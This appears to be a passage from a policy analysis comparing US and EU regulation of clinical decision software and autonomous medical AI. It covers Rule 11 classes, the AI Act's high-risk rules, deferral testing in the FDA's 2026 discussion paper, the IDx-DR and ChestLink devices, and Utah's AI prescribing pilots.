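In the IMDRF's framework, software treats or diagnoses if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It drives clinical management if it helps with diagnosis or treatment, or picks out early signs of disease to guide what happens next. It informs clinical management if it sets out options or gathers information without triggering action in the near term. A condition is critical if an accurate and timely response is vital to avoid death or long-term disability.

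The group's examples show how this works:

- Software that analyses images to diagnose acute stroke, so that doctors can decide on treatment, is class III. The condition is critical and the software diagnoses it.
- An app that detects an abnormal heartbeat and alerts a physician, to guide the physician's diagnosis, is class IIb. The group's reason is that the app drives clinical management.
- Software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms is also class IIb, because it diagnoses a serious condition.
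- Software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA gene mutation is class IIa. Cancer is critical, but the software only informs.

The group offers the grid only as an illustration. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can say with authority what Rule 11 means.

### Where the clinician's role comes back in

The columns of the grid largely measure how much the software leaves to the clinician. For a critical condition, the class falls from III for software that diagnoses, to IIb for software that drives clinical management, to IIa for software that informs it, even though a wrong decision would be just as bad for the patient in each case.

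This is hard to find in Rule 11 itself. The wrong chemotherapy can cause death, so a literal reading of the rule would put the ranking tool in class III. The guidance puts it two classes lower because a doctor chooses from the list. A maker who relies on the grid is therefore trusting courts to accept it. That is probably reasonable, since the group consists of representatives of all the member states, whose authorities settle classification disputes.

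In another of the group's examples, the clinician's role affects the class even more. Software that provides cognitive therapy for depression and adjusts the treatment based on its own diagnostic feedback is class III under Rule 22, which covers treatment devices whose built-in diagnosis largely determines how they manage the patient. If a specialist uses the software's output to choose the therapy, the software is class IIa.

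EU practice takes the clinician's involvement into account but, unlike US law, sets a minimum level of oversight. Under the present guidance, that involvement can lower the software's class to IIa, but a notified body must still assess the product.

Like the US exemption, the grid also has the weakness of depending on how the maker describes the product. A company can describe much the same output as a diagnosis or as information for the doctor to consider, and the second description may put the product a class or two lower. The maker must support its medical claims with clinical evidence, and a notified body can dispute the class. But doctors may treat a suggestion as a diagnosis however the maker labels it.

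### No EU exemption for software that a clinician can check

EU law has no counterpart to the US category of Non-Device CDS. The Medical Device Coordination Group treats software as a device if it combines general medical knowledge with data on a particular patient to recommend a diagnosis or treatment to a professional, even if the professional can see the reasoning. The group does not treat risk of harm as a criterion for whether software is a device, so low-risk software can still qualify, and risk affects only its class.

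The rules come closest to an exclusion for software that does nothing for an individual patient. Searchable libraries of medical literature and programs that display a generic treatment pathway are not devices. Software that only stores or transmits records is also outside the rules. These exclusions apply more to reference works than to software that gives advice.

The two systems therefore treat some ordinary products differently. The FDA accepts warnings about drug interactions as Non-Device CDS, but the EU group's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's record to produce such warnings. A chemotherapy ranking tool with full study reports needs no FDA review, but in the EU it needs a notified body. The EU would probably not share the FDA's distinction between the chemotherapy and depression tools. Each informs a decision about a critical or serious condition, so both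 fall in class IIa on the grid, however much evidence they show the doctor.

Disclosure still matters in the EU, as part of making a device safe to use. It just does not buy an exemption.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds further duties for devices that use AI. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess before sale under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. The MDR is one of those laws.

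The MDR class therefore also determines whether AI software is high-risk under the AI Act. Software in class IIa or above is high-risk because it must be assessed by a notified body. Class I software generally needs no such assessment, so it is not high-risk by this route. A model that a hospital builds and uses under the MDR's in-house provision doesn't need one either, so it is arguably not high-risk by this route.

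An AI system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants and scoring credit. For these uses, the Act makes allowance for human decision-makers. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A program that only tidies up job applications for a recruiter might qualify. But Article 6(3) covers only Annex III systems, so the maker of a class IIa diagnostic program cannot use it by arguing that the doctor makes the real decision.

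Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

In the US, a clinician's ability to review the advice helps to take software out of device regulation, whereas in the EU, Article 14 requires makers of already regulated products to enable human oversight as well. But it sets no minimum for how many of the system's errors the overseers must catch.

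### What the 2026 omnibus changed

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. Under the Act's original timetable, they would have applied from 2 August 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. In May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

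The omnibus postpones the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. Annex III systems must comply earlier, from 2 December 2027.

The omnibus left the MDR in Section A of Annex I, so AI medical devices that need a notified body remain high-risk. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery law.

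But the omnibus requires the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 specifying where duties under the AI Act may be limited because a law such as the MDR already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission may limit the duties in Article 14, but removing them entirely would be hard to justify, because the MDR requires makers to reduce the risk of user error but has no provision on automation bias. Any limit must also not lower the overall level of protection.

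Three smaller changes matter to device makers:

- **Products already on sale.** If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the high-risk rules start to apply, it can go on selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change. A significant change of design ends this protection. Makers thus have a reason to launch before August 2028, and then a reason to hesitate before improving the product.
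- **Safety components.** The new definition covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people. An AI filter that stops a scanner's software from analysing unusable images would probably count. A feature that only makes the scanner more convenient would not, unless its failure was dangerous.
- **Notified bodies.** Those already designated under device law may assess high-risk AI systems, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the requirements apply to devices, so they will presumably need designation under the AI Act by then.

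### The objection that Rule 11 over-classifies

Industry's main complaint is that Rule 11 puts too much software in class IIa or above. The guidance supports this complaint, since six of the nine boxes in its grid are class IIa and none is class I. A program that suggests creams for a mild rash gets the same class as one that ranks chemotherapy drugs. Before the MDR, many makers of stand-alone software could place it in class I and declare conformity themselves. Now they have to find and pay a notified body, and a small company with a low-risk product may decide this is not worth it.

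The Commission accepts part of the complaint. According to RAPS, Al Khayat, a Commission official, said one aim of its proposed reform was to avoid raising the class of software that has limited impact on patients. Some evidence also suggests that the MDR as a whole has been a burden. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that shortages emerged and makers withdrew critical devices from the market after EU device law began to apply. It attributes continuing problems with availability and innovation to the structure of the rules. But this evidence covers devices of every kind, so it does not show how much useful software Rule 11 has kept from patients.

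The reply is that class IIa is the lightest class with any routine outside check, even though the notified body only samples the technical files. If software that defers were in class I, the maker alone would decide three things that even an honest company can easily get wrong: whether the software's threshold was sensible, whether its figures for coverage and selective risk came from suitable patients, and whether those figures would hold at another hospital.

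Still, the objection is a reasonable criticism of the current rule, and it follows from the principle behind that rule. If severity should set the class, a program for mild rashes should not share a class with one for cancer. The argument from harm supports a real bottom class for software whose errors cannot do much damage, but not for dangerous software simply because a doctor can check it.

### The Commission's proposed new Rule 11

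On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Rule 11 as part of a wider reform of device law. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023) would bring the rule's wording closer to the IMDRF grid. Class I would become the formal default, with higher classes for more serious uses. The words that decide the class would include "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing". The role that software plays alongside the clinician now affects the class only through guidance. Because "inform" and "drive" come from the grid, the proposal would make that role part of the law.

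Commentators disagree about what the proposal would do. deGRANDSON, a consultancy, expects the vast majority of stand-alone medical software to move to class I, where makers could certify it themselves. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the changes as modest and as confirming that almost all medical device software is at least class IIa. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, welcomes the aim of putting more software in class I but thinks the draft fails to achieve it, even though it makes class I the formal default.

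The forecasts differ because the same text could put most software in class I or very little, depending on how widely authorities read "serious" and "inform". The IMDRF sorts its nine boxes into four risk categories, and the MDR has four classes. If each category became the corresponding class, three boxes would drop from IIa to I: software that informs decisions about a serious condition, and software that informs or drives decisions about a non-serious one. The depression ranking tool would then be in class I, while the chemotherapy tool would stay in class IIa. But nearly any illness carries some "risk of causing" serious harm if a doctor treats it wrongly, so a cautious authority could leave very little in class I.

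COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* makes much the same complaint. COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, supports the Commission's aim but finds all three expressions too open to interpretation and proposes other wording. The Commission seems aware of the difficulty, since Al Khayat called it "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words". So far, deGRANDSON's forecast looks too confident. Industry bodies would benefit if most software moved to class I, so they would have little reason to ask for changes if the draft clearly did that.

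Software that moved to class I would generally no longer need a notified body assessment, and so would lose its high-risk status under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. It would still be a device, and its maker would still have to carry out a clinical evaluation and monitor it after sale. But a tool that informs a doctor's decision about a serious condition could reach the market with no outside review, as it can in the US. In the EU, the tool would qualify based on its role and the patient's condition, without having to meet the FDA's tests for disclosure.

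The proposal would also move the MDR to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where machinery is now listed. Article 14 would then no longer bind device makers directly. Instead, the Commission would gain the power to write AI requirements into device law. If this became law before August 2028, Article 14 in its present form might never apply to medical devices.

Supporters of the move think the two laws duplicate each other. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, stresses that the MDR has long applied to medical software whether it uses AI or traditional algorithms. That is true, but general device rules may not cover problems particular to AI. Several national governments support a single framework for AI devices, according to the Council's report, though some want to add to the powers the Commission proposes. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants notified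 bodies that assess high-risk AI devices to meet specific AI requirements as well.

All of this is still a proposal. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026. In June, the Council had given early 2027 as Parliament's target.

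The Council appears to be further behind. By 5 June its working party had nearly finished a first reading of the whole proposal, but the governments had not agreed a common position. They broadly welcomed the reform, but several worried about the combined effect of so many simplifications. A vote in December would settle only Parliament's position, and the present Rule 11 remains the law until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

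## The case for letting software decide alone within tested limits

The third view is that software may decide alone within tested limits, so a clinician need not look at every case. A regulator would test the hand-off to a clinician as part of the device, because a program that decides a case it should have passed on has failed, however good its other answers are.

Michael Abramoff, an ophthalmologist at the University of Iowa, supports letting software decide alone within tested limits. He founded Digital Diagnostics, whose software screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, sells software that issues final reports on some normal chest X-rays. More recently, several doctors and policy researchers have proposed licensing clinical AI roughly as states license clinicians. The two companies have a commercial interest, but they have also had to submit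 their products to a regulator's assessment.

### Why a second look may not help

The argument starts with a shortage of clinicians. Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices, and many patients miss their yearly eye examination because it requires a separate appointment. In a trial published in 2024, Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an autonomous AI examination during an ordinary diabetes visit or to the usual referral. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. The trial shows how much care patients can miss while they wait for a specialist, although it measured completed examinations and not accuracy.

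Review can also introduce errors. The program in the earlier worked example answers 800 cases and gets 16 wrong. Suppose a clinician reads all 800, catches half of the program's errors and mistakenly overturns 1% of its correct answers. The clinician removes 8 errors and adds about 8 new ones (1% of 784), so 800 readings leave the total almost unchanged. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

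program's error rate × share of its errors the clinician catches > program's accuracy × share of its correct answers the clinician overturns

As the program improves, the left side shrinks, and reviewers have to be more careful to correct as many errors as they introduce. The percentages here are invented, and real reviewers may do much better. The sum also treats all errors as equal. If the clinician catches missed cancers but orders a few unnecessary scans, the review may be well worth doing. Still, supporters reasonably argue that review needs evidence too. They would have clinicians review the 200 deferred cases, where the program would be wrong 20% of the time, before the 800 where it is wrong 2% of the time.

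### IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised Digital Diagnostics' IDx-DR through the De Novo route (DEN180001). It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It is for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, the retinal damage that diabetes causes. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software returns one of three results.

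| Result | What happens next |
|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy detected | The clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist |
| Negative for more than mild retinopathy | The patient returns for another test in 12 months |
| Insufficient quality | Staff retake the photographs, with drops to widen the pupils if necessary; if that fails, the patient goes to an eye specialist |

The company's trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had no experience of retinal imaging and received four hours of training, so the test was closer to ordinary use than if specialists had run it. A separate reading centre judged each patient's eyes from more extensive photographs and retinal scans, without seeing the software's output. The company committed in advance to beating 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the software detects) and 82.5% specificity (the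 share of healthy patients it clears).

The reading centre made a diagnosis for 852 patients, and the software gave a result for 819 of them, or 96.1%. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. The published paper, by Abramoff and colleagues, gives 87.2% and 90.7% because it adjusts for the fact that the company deliberately recruited some higher-risk patients.

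Coverage was 96.1% and selective risk was 11% (90 errors in 819 results). That error rate is less worrying than it looks for a device that works alone, because a specialist could correct most of the errors. The 65 patients with false alarms would see a specialist, but the 25 whose disease the software missed would go home and not be tested again for a year. The device therefore makes the final decision only when its result is negative, and about 4% of the negative results in the trial (25 of 581) were wrong.

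IDx-DR returns "insufficient quality" only when the images are too poor to analyze. It has no separate result for a clear photograph that is hard to classify, so a borderline eye still gets a positive or negative result. The trial therefore tested how often patients had usable images, but it couldn't test deferral to a clinician when the software's confidence is low.

The FDA put IDx-DR in class II with special controls that now apply to similar products. Makers must report performance across the range of results the device can give, test it under the expected conditions of use, and train operators to take good images. Two later autonomous products for diabetic retinopathy, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, could use IDx-DR as a predicate and reached the market through 510(k)s.

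### ChestLink, which reports only normal X-rays

In 2022, Oxipit announced that its ChestLink software had received a CE mark as a class IIb device, which allows it to be sold in the EU. ChestLink looks for 75 kinds of abnormality on a chest X-ray. If it rules them all out with high confidence, it issues a final report that no radiologist reads. It passes every other X-ray to a radiologist, so it never diagnoses a disease on its own.

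This makes ChestLink much more cautious than IDx-DR. Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It would have correctly reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays without a radiologist, or 7.8% of the whole set. It would have referred 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal ones to a radiologist, while the radiologists' original reports had flagged only about 72% of them. This comparison makes the software look better than it is, because it reached its figure partly by also referring nearly three-quarters of the normal X-rays. It would have reported the other ten abnormal X-rays as normal, about one in thirteen of its unsupervised reports, though only one of the ten had a finding the study classed as critical.

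Most of the patients in that test had something wrong with them. In general practice, where most chest X-rays are normal, ChestLink could report a larger share alone, and fewer of those reports would probably be wrong. "Tested limits" therefore have to cover the setting as well as the type of image.

ChestLink is in the same class that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group suggests for an app that detects an abnormal heartbeat and alerts a physician. In ChestLink's case, working without a physician did not lead to class III.

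### UpDoc, a language model inside a fixed protocol

The FDA cleared UpDoc's software on 23 December 2025 through a 510(k) (K253281). A clinician supervises it, so it is less autonomous than the other two, but it is relevant because it uses a large language model, which can produce almost any text, for a narrow medical task. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA had cleared "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside".

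A hypothetical insulin protocol illustrates this division. A doctor sets the rules: if the patient's morning glucose stays above target for three days, raise the dose by two units; if any reading is dangerously low, stop and alert the clinic; never exceed a set maximum. The language model prompts the patient for the readings and extracts the numbers from the reply. Ordinary code then applies the doctor's rules, and the model explains the result in plain language.

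In such a design the model cannot invent a dose, however hard the patient pleads, because it does not set the dose. The protocol also specifies when to defer, so a tester can enter every relevant combination of readings and confirm that the dangerous ones are sent to the clinic. Such a test is impossible when deferral depends on a model's free-text output.

The protocol does nothing about mistakes in the conversation, though. If the patient says "one fifteen" and the model records 150, the code will correctly calculate a dose for the wrong reading. If the patient mentions chest pain and the protocol has no rule for it, the model has to recognise the danger. A maker would need to test how well the model records readings and recognises dangers, as well as testing the rules.

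### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's most detailed published ideas about testing deferral are in its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and it does not specify what evidence makers should submit or address whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Some lawyers have concerns about that authority where a device can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

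*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) places each software function on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. Its levels are information that directs nobody, information that directs an action, action under a professional's supervision, and full autonomy. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Innolitics gives several of the paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low. Telling someone whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though the software only supplies information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting a set of orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. The FDA is therefore at least prepared to discuss autonomous prescribing as a possible device function.

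The difference between informing a patient and directing one is a matter of degree. An output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the output less directive. The phrase can look like deferral, but the software has still told the patient what to do, and no named clinician has received the case. The FDA would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions.

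Lenz compares the axes to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which considers the probability and severity of harm. In this comparison, less oversight means a higher probability of harm. Supporters of autonomy could fairly object that this assumption needs testing, since a reviewer who overturns correct answers may not lower that probability at all. The paper also has something in common with the US exemption for decision support, which requires independent review. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA connects this requirement to whether a user knows enough to evaluate an output. For the same reason, the agency asks whether software carries more risk when it is meant for patients or for generalists doing a specialist's work.

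### How the FDA might test deferral

The FDA is considering two stages of testing before sale. The first, benchmarking, would run the finished product through large numbers of prepared cases without affecting anyone's care. Innolitics lists ten elements that such a benchmark could cover, and the three on safety would in effect test deferral.

| Element | What the software should do | How it could fail |
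|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Recognise an emergency and escalate it in time | Reassure too readily, or send people to emergency care who do not need it |
| Scope | Stay within its intended use despite trick prompts, emotional manipulation or a long conversation | Drift outside its scope, or refuse requests that fall within it |
| Calibration and deferral | Show how uncertain it is and defer to a clinician when it should | Sound confident about contested or outdated information |

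The FDA would count a program as unsafe if it sent everyone to the emergency department, even though it would never miss a heart attack. Hall Render lists the harms of over-escalation as unnecessary care, strain on resources, anxious patients and gradual loss of trust. Under-escalation can delay needed care. Because refusing too often is also a failure, a maker could not pass by raising the threshold until the software answered almost nothing.

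Makers would set their scoring rules and pass marks in advance, so someone would still have to decide how many needless trips to hospital are as bad as one missed heart attack. This is the same problem as choosing c in Chow's rule. Two makers with different answers could give the same software different marks.

The other seven elements cover clinical skills, such as calculating doses and gathering information, along with consistency across repeated runs, performance in different groups of patients, and the behavior of agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. The FDA would want these systems to detect when a tool has failed and to stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

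The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check that benchmark results hold in practice. It could use past patients' data, trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases or a prospective study. It could also use shadow deployment, where the software runs in a working clinic but nobody treating the patient sees its output. This seems especially useful for a device meant to work alone, because it shows which cases the software would have decided itself without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

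The paper suggests comparing the software with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). It adds that the right comparison may involve a clinician and device working together or the device working alone, depending on the intended use. Matching the median is a reasonable aim if patients would otherwise see no one, but it is harder to defend in a specialist centre, where the software might replace a doctor who is much better than the median.

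Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not connect the grid to US classes I to III or specify how much evidence each part of it would need. The FDA also asks whether closer monitoring after sale could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away, and notes that the FDA began authorising plans for future changes to AI devices years before it had guidance on them. Individual decisions such as the UpDoc clearance may therefore shape the rules before there is a formal policy.

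Some generative AI devices are already reaching patients without premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has included them in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from it while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

### Licensing software like a clinician

The FDA took its two-stage approach partly from proposals to treat clinical AI more like a clinician. According to Innolitics, the discussion paper cites a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, published in *JAMA* in 2026, and work by Patel and Blumenthal and by Freyer and colleagues. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's summary of two such papers, which describe generative AI as "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules.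 The two papers propose licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

The reasoning is based on how doctors are trained. Examiners can't test a medical student on every patient the student will ever meet, so they test a sample, supervisors watch the new doctor at work, and independence comes gradually. Similarly, no test set could cover everything people might type into a program that accepts any question. Deferral also fits this model, because a junior doctor who doesn't know when to call a senior colleague is not ready to work alone, even with excellent exam results.

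An examination is informative about a person because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can manage a complicated case of heart failure can almost certainly do the simple arithmetic for a dose. Software can be excellent at the first and unreliable at the second, so a good score on a sample of cases may reveal less about how it will handle others. The software may also have been trained on the examination questions. The FDA recognises that public benchmarks can have this problem, and that they may become too easy or fail to represent real patients. It would evaluate the complete product as patients or clinicians will use it, and would want expert graders independent of the maker, even when the grader is itself a language model.

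The FDA has borrowed the method of assessment but has not proposed licensing the software. Under its approach, the software would remain a device with a stated intended use, and passing the tests would not allow it to practise medicine in general.

### What doctors and business told the FDA

In its October 2026 comments on the discussion paper, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight to protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. It is much less open to the licensing analogy, and titled one article *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. In June, its House of Delegates adopted policies that keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). A resolution submitted for that meeting (AMA, 2026) proposed model legislation stating that AI will not substitute for a physician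 in prescribing or managing care. The resolution would also have the AMA seek to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

These positions are compatible because the AMA can support careful regulation of AI as a tool while opposing its recognition as a practitioner. They leave less room for a product like ChestLink, which is useful because no physician reads some of the X-rays. Physicians have a professional interest in the outcome and the companies have a commercial one, but neither interest determines whether the software is safe. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that other provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for how these devices perform.

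The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to different parts of the paper. It wants the two axes to guide risk management and how much evidence a maker needs, but not to become a new classification system or automatically trigger a particular route to market. It agrees that "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive, but argues that makers also need to know what does. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and for requirements that rise gradually, so that a small difference in how a maker describes a product does not greatly change its obligations.

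The Chamber also opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that gives a patient something to discuss at a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. This distinction is sensible, but the Chamber would also consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before someone acts on it, which would again raise the question of whether such reviews work.

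The Chamber prefers testing software on specific tasks to testing its "competency", a word it thinks implies a human-like general ability. It would test whether software gathers the right information, identifies suitable treatments and recognises when to escalate, and would have makers report where the software is unreliable. This approach fits the case for tested limits better than a general licence does. IDx-DR's trial, for example, supports only one decision about one disease.

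### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than the FDA in letting AI act alone. A state office can relax state rules for a company that agrees to test its AI under supervision. In the first prescribing pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. A renewal is a fairly limited decision because a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the treatment.

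A second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes how physician review loosens in stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- From then until the 500th, a physician reviews decisions after the AI has made them.
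- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so both its possible actions and the likely harm are limited.

If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate there is roughly a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne creams, but it is too high to let software prescribe a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. These estimates hold only if the physicians notice every serious error and later patients resemble the first 500.

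Utah can relax its own rules on who may prescribe, but it cannot waive federal device law. Software that chooses an acne treatment for a patient appears to meet the federal definition of a device, because its maker intends it to treat a disease. As long as a physician approves each prescription, the maker might argue that the software only advises a professional and so qualifies for the decision-support exemption. That argument would fail if the software analysed photographs of the skin, and it becomes very hard to sustain once the software prescribes without prior approval.

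The company's best counterargument is probably that prescribing is the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. But federal law requires prescriptions for prescription-only drugs to come from a practitioner "licensed by law", and it is unclear whether a state pilot can give software that status. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state, in this case Utah, had authorised it and the FDA had also approved, cleared or authorised the product.

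### The objection that autonomy removes the last check

A clinician who reads every case might notice a mistake that the software makes with high confidence. An autonomous device removes that check for the cases it decides alone, and deferring low-confidence cases cannot make up for it. A clinician may also notice problems the software was not designed to detect. An ophthalmologist examining a patient for diabetic damage might find glaucoma, while IDx-DR checks only for retinopathy. AMA chief executive John Whyte, quoted by Physicians Practice, says AI "cannot replace physician judgment".

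Supporters would answer that there is often no last check to remove. Many of the patients IDx-DR screens would otherwise have had no eye examination that year, so the relevant comparison is with no check at all. Where a clinician is available, the maker can still have someone read a random sample of the cases the software decides alone. This won't catch every wrong result, but it can reveal a rising error rate that a tired clinician reviewing one case after another might miss.

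This reply is strong for IDx-DR, which brings screening to people who may not otherwise get it, with every positive result sent to a specialist and everyone else tested again after a year. It is weaker for ChestLink in a hospital that already has radiologists, because the software removes a reading that a radiologist would have done, and the patient may have no reason to come back. Stroke treatment has to start within hours, so a later test or a weekly audit would come too late for the patient. A maker who wanted software to rule out strokes alone would need far stronger evidence about the software's confident errors than the makers of either device had to provide.

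## Whether adding deferral changes the risk class

Under current US and EU law, adding deferral to a program rarely changes its risk class by itself, even though the program no longer answers the cases it is most likely to get wrong. The class depends mainly on what the program does when it answers, who acts on the answer and how ill the patients are. Neither the FDA nor the EU authorities appear to have issued a rule specifically on deferral, so makers have to work out its effect from rules written for other purposes.

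### One antibiotic program in six versions

In its guidance on decision support, the FDA describes a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Suppose a company sells such a program to hospitals for use with stable adults who have kidney infections, so the doctor has time to consider the choice. Under the EU's grid for Rule 11, this condition is serious but not critical. The table shows how six versions of the program would probably be classified.

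| What the program does | Likely US status, with the deciding words | Likely EU class, with the deciding words | Nearest official example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists suitable drugs with reasons | Non-Device CDS: "supporting or providing recommendations" | IIa: "information which is used to take decisions" | US: treatment options for pneumonia symptoms. EU: ranked chemotherapy options, IIa |
| Names one drug | Device under enforcement discretion: "only one option is clinically appropriate" | IIa: same words as above | US: this same program. EU: none |
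| Names one drug, but abstains if inputs are missing | Device under enforcement discretion: same words as above | IIa: same words as above | None |
| Places the order itself unless it defers | Device, probably class II through De Novo: fails because it would "replace or direct" the clinician's judgment | IIb: "serious deterioration" | None |
| Names one drug or abstains, and also reads a chest image | Device, probably class II: "medical image" | IIb if it diagnoses pneumonia: "serious deterioration" | US: this program with spectroscopy data. EU: none |
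| Names one drug or abstains, for suspected sepsis | Device, probably class II: "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" | IIb or III: "death or an irreversible deterioration" | US: sepsis alarm. EU: software that diagnoses acute stroke, III |

Only the US entry for the program that names one drug comes from an official example of the same product. The other entries are interpretations of the texts, and a regulator could disagree. The EU classes also rely on the grid, which is not binding. A patient with a severe penicillin allergy can die from the wrong antibiotic, so under a literal reading of Rule 11, even the program that lists drugs could fall in class III.

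Naming one drug instead of listing several matters more in the US than in the EU. In the US, the program becomes a device, though it may fall under enforcement discretion. In the EU, the program moves from informing the doctor's decision to driving it, but either role is class IIa for a serious condition. If a notified body decides that doctors will act on the named drug almost at once, it could count the program as treating the patient, which would make it class IIb.

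The version that places orders is the hardest to classify in the US because it may have no predicate. The FDA (2024) put an "adjunctive open loop fluid therapy recommender" in class II. "Open loop" means that a person carries out the recommendation. The FDA has also put some software that adjusts an insulin pump automatically in class II, so acting without a person does not necessarily put a device in class III. Most AI devices so far have been class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

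The EU is stricter about machines that both measure and treat. Rule 22 lists closed-loop systems as an example of class III devices. If the antibiotic program controlled an infusion pump instead of sending an order to a nurse, it could also be class III.

### How abstaining can support a clinician's review

The abstaining version gives no recommendation if, for example, the record has no allergy history. This can help its maker satisfy Criterion 4 of the US exemption, on independent review, because it draws the doctor's attention to one of the "unknowns". The software in the FDA's kidney failure example still lists treatments when information is missing. The abstaining version goes further, because the doctor cannot follow a recommendation made without the missing information.

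If a program defers by showing a blank screen, the doctor has nothing to review. The program should at least name the missing information and explain why it matters, as in "No recommendation: allergy history missing, and the likely drug is a penicillin." Makers might also need to test whether doctors understand such messages. At a town hall in March 2026, Faruq and Deoras said that the FDA has no specific recommendations on usability tests but may ask for information about them if it doubts that a program meets Criterion 4.

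Abstaining could also keep a program within the FDA's policy on single recommendations. The program could recommend a single drug only when no other is suitable, and otherwise show a list or abstain. The FDA already accepts a similar design for software that suggests diagnoses.

A high confidence score doesn't establish that only one drug is suitable. If doctors at the hospital that supplied the training data nearly always prescribed drug A out of habit, when drug B would have worked as well, a model trained to predict their choices may give A a score of 95%. To show that only A is suitable, the model's maker would need clinical evidence, such as a guideline, that B is inappropriate for the patient.

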